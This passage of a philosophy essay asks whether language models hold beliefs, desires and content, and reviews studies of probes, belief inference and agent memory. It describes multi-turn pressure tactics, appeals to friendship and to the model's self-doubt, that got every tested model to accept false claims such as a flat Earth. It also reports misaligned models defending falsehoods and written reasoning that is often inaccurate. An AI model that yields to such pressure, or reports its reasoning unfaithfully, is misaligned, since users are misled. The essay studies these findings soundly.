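Smolin and Wilder estimated these values on most of the cases, then tested them on the cases they had held back. They inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions scored 0.8 to 0.95 at ordering the cases correctly, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that a model's answers come from several unrelated tendencies.

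In a harder test, they estimated the formula from two domains and predicted answers in the third, from two wordings and predicted answers in the third, or held out a domain and a wording at once. Predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much less accurate for weaker ones. Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often acted only at a higher *z* when the prompt described the decision as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

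### What the hidden number is about

This is good evidence that the strongest models have something with part of the causal role of a belief, at least for decisions of this kind, but much weaker evidence that they have content of their own. Smolin and Wilder find *z* without examining the model's internals, and we call it a degree of belief that Jamie is a werewolf because the experimenter's prompts are all about Jamie. Someone who denies that anything has content could accept every result and treat *z* as a label for a state that causes votes and bets.

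Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could say this. They point out that people are inconsistent too, so the occasional contradictory answer doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs.

One of their checks does involve the outside world. It tests whether a model's decisions reveal anything about who is really ill, or really a werewolf, that *z* leaves out. For highly capable models, the decisions added very little, so these models don't seem to act on information missing from *z*. But the check can't show by itself that *z* tracks kidney disease, because a model would still pass if neither *z* nor its decisions had anything to do with patients' kidneys.

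For an interpretationist, the predictions may be enough to attribute beliefs. Smolin and Wilder quote a version of this view from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), which requires the predictions to treat the system as rational. By this standard, the strongest models come close to having beliefs about Jamie. The case that they have desires is weaker because most of the prompts specify the model's goal.

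Simpler devices would pass the test. A medical calculator that works out a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold would give perfectly consistent answers, but few people would say it believes anything. An interpretationist can reply that we already know the calculator's formula, so we don't need to attribute beliefs to it to predict what it does. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a language model will vote after reading a long argument between seven players. This reply is fair, but it makes having beliefs depend partly on whether we have an easier way to predict the system.

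A model's belief about Jamie seems to belong to the model in a particular conversation, whereas its belief about the capital of France may be common to all its conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. Two copies of one model can therefore reach different views of Jamie, just as two people can after reading the same transcript.

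### Talking a model out of it

People hold some beliefs so firmly that they would sooner distrust an argument than give them up. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for such beliefs in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They told the models that the Earth is flat, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. The models at first rejected these claims, and the researchers then pressed the models for up to 20 turns.

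The user might apply personal pressure by saying that friends should trust each other, or by asking the model to take a risk and stop hiding behind its training data. The user might also apply philosophical pressure by getting the model to admit that its convictions only reflect statistics in its training data, and then arguing that it can't be sure about the Moon landing. Neither kind of pressure gave the model any evidence about the Moon, Spain or arithmetic.

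The researchers got every model to either accept a false claim or suspend judgement. The October models usually did so within three to eight turns. Some of the February models resisted appeals to friendship but gave way to arguments about whether they could know anything.

These results don't show that the models had no beliefs. Most human beliefs aren't core beliefs, and someone who thinks a friend lives in Germany will readily change her mind if told that the friend has moved. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the models didn't protect these five claims as people are supposed to protect core beliefs. They didn't test people in the same conversations. They also count a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in even one of five runs, so the result shows that models can give way but not how often they do.

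We also don't know whether a model that says the Earth is flat still relies on the Earth's being round. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but a model could be going along with the user without any sign of this in its answer. We could test this by offering the model Smolin and Wilder's bets after it has given way. If it still bet that the Earth is round, its agreement would look like politeness.

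In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked several fairly small open models factual questions and varied the user's next message. Asking again or agreeing with the model almost never corrected a wrong answer. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, repeated 81 wrong answers when asked again. Further asking corrected two of these, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on the phrasing. But stating a plausible wrong answer also caused many models that had answered correctly to switch to a wrong answer. The models responded to information from the user, as believers do, but they weren't good at telling whether to trust it.

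### Looking for truth inside

Researchers can also look inside a model for a state that distinguishes what it takes to be true from what it merely says. Their usual tool is a truth probe. They give the model many true and false statements, and after each one they record the activations in one of its layers as a list of numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ. Then they look for weights and a constant such that the score

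*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. If the score also separates true from false statements that played no part in choosing the weights, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that usually goes with it.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used such probes on models that were playing historical figures. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false claim that light travels through an invisible ether. On the probes' scale, false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After training on 300 answers in a character's voice, Llama 3.3 70B took on the character's identity about 98 per cent of the time, but the score for falsehoods that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05.

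They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. In a Llama model trained this way, the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators rose by 0.28. When challenged, the model stood by false claims 56 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the model trained to play a character. Two models that both say false things can therefore differ a good deal internally.

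The probe's score didn't always match the model's behaviour, however. A more thorough method of character training made the model defend its character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the misaligned model defended false claims, but raised the probe's score by only 0.12. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in a text, rather than whether the model believes it.

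Tran's experiments give another reason for caution. Four measures of a model's confidence moved in different directions during the same conversation: its stated confidence, the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, the probability that it would call that answer true, and the reading of a probe. As a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B went on, for example, the model's stated confidence fell while the probability of its words often rose. The probe's reading rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so in that model it seemed to track persistence more than truth. The probe result had some support in one other model but didn't hold up in four more.

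Tran concludes that the four measures can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. This is compatible with the findings of Smolin and Wilder, who inferred their number from answers alone and found that it worked best for models more capable than those Tran tested. But Tran's result means that inferring one number from a model's answers doesn't show that the model has a single corresponding internal state.

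### When does an inner state count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling such a state a belief. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* On subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs, what we read from the state is mostly true.
- *Coherence.* The readings are logically consistent and don't change when we rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning.
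- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use.* The model uses the state, in the way a believer would, to decide what to write.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to attribute beliefs to a language model. The test sentences in an early experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. A probe could fail in this way if it had learned only that "Paris" and "capital of France" often occur together, because it would give the sentence and its negation the same high score.

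Coherence isn't enough either, because many properties besides truth obey the same logic, such as being true in a particular imaginary world. Uniformity is a different sort of standard, which Herrmann and Levinstein adopt partly because it makes models easier to study. A model that kept track of truth in several different ways might still have beliefs. They report weak evidence that models don't meet this standard, since the pattern that marks truth seems to differ between positive and negated sentences about cities.

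To test for use, a researcher can shift a model's activations so that the probe classifies "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably using the state. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applies the four standards to classifiers of this kind, and judges that accuracy and use seem satisfied and coherence seems partly satisfied. Part of its evidence is that the classifier's readings stayed the same when a model was told to deceive. This shows that the readings don't just follow the model's words, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the state when it generates text.

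Even a state that met all four standards would be only part of a belief. A high score means that the model treats some sentence as true, but every true sentence gets a high score. The difference between accepting that Paris is in France and accepting that seven is greater than two must lie elsewhere in the activations.

### States cut off from inference

Human minds also contain states that carry information without being beliefs. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich 1978) gives the example of someone who can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical but can't say how. Her brain presumably stores information about the grammar of her language, which helps produce her judgement. Stich calls such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief.

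He thinks beliefs differ from them in two ways. A normal adult can usually report what she believes and become conscious of it. Her beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to produce almost any further belief. Suppose that *r* is a rule of grammar stored in her brain, and she comes to believe that if *r* is correct, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because her general reasoning can't use the stored rule. But if she had read about *r* in a book and believed it, she probably would.

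This is also why no "that"-clause reports her subdoxastic state. The obvious candidate, "she believes that *r*", is false. Stich allows that the state can still represent *r*, by which he means that it resembles the belief that *r* in some useful respect, so he doesn't conclude that it has no content.

His distinction helps with language models. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine editing a model's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, so that the model predicts "is" next instead of "are". If the representation affects only the choice of verb, it is like the speaker's stored grammar. If it also affects the model's output when a prompt asks how many people are in the story, it is more like a belief.

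In the Werewolf games, *z* affects votes, bets and judgements of probability, but all of these concern whether Jamie is a werewolf. We could test for promiscuity by adding an arbitrary premise, such as "If Jamie is a werewolf, Casey has been lying", and checking whether the model trusts Casey less as *z* rises. Sturgeon and colleagues ran a similar test, asking models questions whose answers depended on an implanted falsehood. The misaligned models reasoned from the falsehood 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the models trained to play a character.

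The other feature is harder to apply. A language model can often report that it thinks Jamie is a werewolf, but Stich means a report accompanied by conscious awareness. Anyone who thinks belief requires such awareness has to settle whether models are conscious before deciding whether they have beliefs.

### A log of a machine's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a more ambitious goal for researchers, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would use facts about a system's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, to list the system's propositional attitudes as they changed. For a program playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square would win, and then the goal of making that move.

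Chalmers explains that a list of active concepts isn't enough to identify a system's beliefs, because the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition isn't enough, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

Current methods supply parts of a log. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations so that a probe read a black piece as white, the network's moves changed as if the piece were white. But researchers have to choose what each probe looks for, so probes can't discover propositions that nobody has anticipated. Another method finds millions of features in a model without researchers specifying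 them in advance, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but most of these features seem to be concepts rather than whole propositions. Models also write out their reasoning in English, which would be an ideal log if it weren't often incomplete or inaccurate.

The larger gap is in the theory, because knowing every activation in a network doesn't tell us what the activations are about unless we also know what gives a state its content. Chalmers says nobody has a complete theory of this. Most existing theories rely on what a state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. He thinks information explains the content of perception well but is less helpful for ideas such as addition or democracy. He thinks use explains these better but often leaves their content indeterminate. The Othello experiment is persuasive because both approaches give the state the same content. The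 state varies with the piece on the square, and the network uses it to choose moves that suit that piece.

Chalmers also expects that some entries might not be expressible in any human language, and that researchers might have to invent notation for them. We have the same problem with Fido's thoughts about bones. A goal could still matter a great deal to us even if we couldn't put its content into words.

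What a model believes may also depend on its surroundings, and this difficulty can arise in practice because exact copies of language models are common. Suppose two separate games produce identical transcripts, and two copies of a model read one each and go through identical computations. Both judge that Jamie is a werewolf, but this is true only in the first game. The first copy seems to be right and the second wrong, although nothing inside them differs. A log based only on computations would have to describe both states in the same way, perhaps as the judgement that the player called "Jamie" in this transcript is a werewolf. Chalmers thinks such descriptions would serve most purposes.

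Chalmers answers people who deny that machines have minds by broadening the idea of a propositional attitude. He says that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. This avoids the dispute about minds but not the one about content, since the thermostat's representation is still supposed to be right or wrong. If Rosenberg is correct that no natural fact makes any state right or wrong, a thought log (a record of a system's propositional attitudes over time) could still help us predict the system, but its entries would be labels we assign to its states.

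### Explaining machine minds away

In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving offspring, yet people keep track of the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Keeping track of the truth might similarly help a model predict text. This is a good reply, though it shows only that models could have beliefs.

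In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues suggested understanding chatbots as playing roles. The probe experiments partly fit this idea, since a model playing Darwin says what Darwin would say while the probe readings hardly change. But they also suggest that something in the model stays much the same from one role to another. If that is the model's own estimate of what is true, the role-play account is incomplete.

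Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two general ways of arguing that language models have no mental states. One is to point to mistakes that a real thinker wouldn't make. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle made clear that the mother had died. But people make similar mistakes, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often say two, although Noah built the Ark.

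The other way to argue against attributing beliefs to models appeals to how they work or came about. A critic might say that we don't need beliefs to explain a model's answers, because matrix multiplication explains them. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that neurons explain what people do in the same sense, and this doesn't obviously show that people have no beliefs. They add that such an explanation would fit any output, so we can't use it to predict what the model will say next.

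Another objection is that language models have the wrong history for their words to mean anything. Emily Bender and others have argued that a model can't understand language because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent people's intentions from text, and that nobody has shown that such a history is necessary for understanding. This objection deserves more attention than the one about matrices, because several leading theories of content make content depend on history. But not all of them rule out content in machines. On Shea's theory, learning from feedback is a suitable history, and training a network is a form of it. It is less clear whether the resulting content would be about werewolves or only about the word "werewolf".

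Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism, the view that we may attribute beliefs and desires to language models if we use an undemanding account of these states, but should be much more careful about attributing consciousness. Their main example of an undemanding account is Fodor's. On his account, a belief requires no feelings or self-awareness, but it must be true or false, so it must have content. Their replies therefore don't address Rosenberg's and Hutto's arguments, and anyone persuaded by those arguments will find even this account of belief too demanding.

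### Agents that write their beliefs down

Some artificial agents seem to avoid the problem of reading a network's states, because they keep their beliefs and goals in text files. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a description of its job, relationships and goals. A program records the agent's observations in English, and a language model picks out the important ones, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day.

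One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of belief and desire apply to such agents. A dispositionalist will find that they act in ways that would bring about what they want if their beliefs were true. An interpretationist will find it hard to make sense of their conversations without mentioning the party. The agents also seem to meet Fodor's conditions, with English as their language of thought, since their files contain sentences that can be true or false and that affect what they do.

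Other theories of belief require more than this. If belief involves being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, as Schwitzgebel holds, agents without consciousness are at best borderline believers. They may also not count as believers under theories that define belief by the details of human psychology.

These agents have the separate beliefs that Ramsey, Stich and Garon couldn't find in their network. A programmer can delete the sentence about the party without changing the rest of the file. It is also much easier to say what the agents believe than what Fido believes.

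But English words in a file don't determine what the agent's states are about. Like the words on Otto's inner screen, the sentence "I am planning a party" needs more than its wording to be about a party. It might get its content from the people whose language it belongs to, as a sentence in a book does. The file would then mean something to us, but we would still have to ask whether it means anything to the agent. Or the sentence might get its content from how the agent uses it. But that use depends on the language model that reads the file, so we would then have to ask what, if anything, the model's states are about.

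### Desires that nothing could satisfy

Whether an artificial agent's states have content also matters morally. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether things can go well or badly for such an agent. One popular theory says that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. On this theory, if the agent in Smallville wants to hold a party, the agent is better off if the party takes place. Some versions also require the agent to be attracted to the party, not just disposed to bring it about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent could meet this condition if its plans came from reasoning about its basic goals.

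All of this assumes that the agent's desire is a desire for something. Suppose instead that the agent has a state with the causal role of a desire but no content. It would still make the agent go around town with invitations, but it would have no satisfaction condition, so nothing would count as satisfying or frustrating it, whether forty guests came or none. On the desire theory, such a state therefore could not affect how well things go for the agent.

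An engineer who describes an agent only by its circuits and the causal roles of its states hasn't shown that its desires lack content, because she has left content out of her description. If a desire has content that can't be put into words, that is a practical problem for us but not an objection to the theory, since the desire would still have a satisfaction condition. We might frustrate it without ever being able to say what the agent wanted.

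Other theories of wellbeing depend less on content. If wellbeing consists in pleasure, and pleasure is a kind of feeling, then a creature with no contentful states could still be well or badly off. But many philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire. They say, for instance, that a pleasant experience is one the subject wants to have or to continue. A contentless state couldn't be a desire to have or continue an experience, so on this account a creature with no contentful states couldn't feel pleasure.

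If Rosenberg is right, no person or machine has ever had a desire with a satisfaction condition, so on the desire theory nothing has ever gone well or badly for anyone. Most people will be more certain that it is bad for a thirsty person to go without water than they are of any premise about content. They could give up the desire theory, or they could take this certainty as a reason to think that something does give human desires their content, and then ask whether the agents in Smallville have it too.
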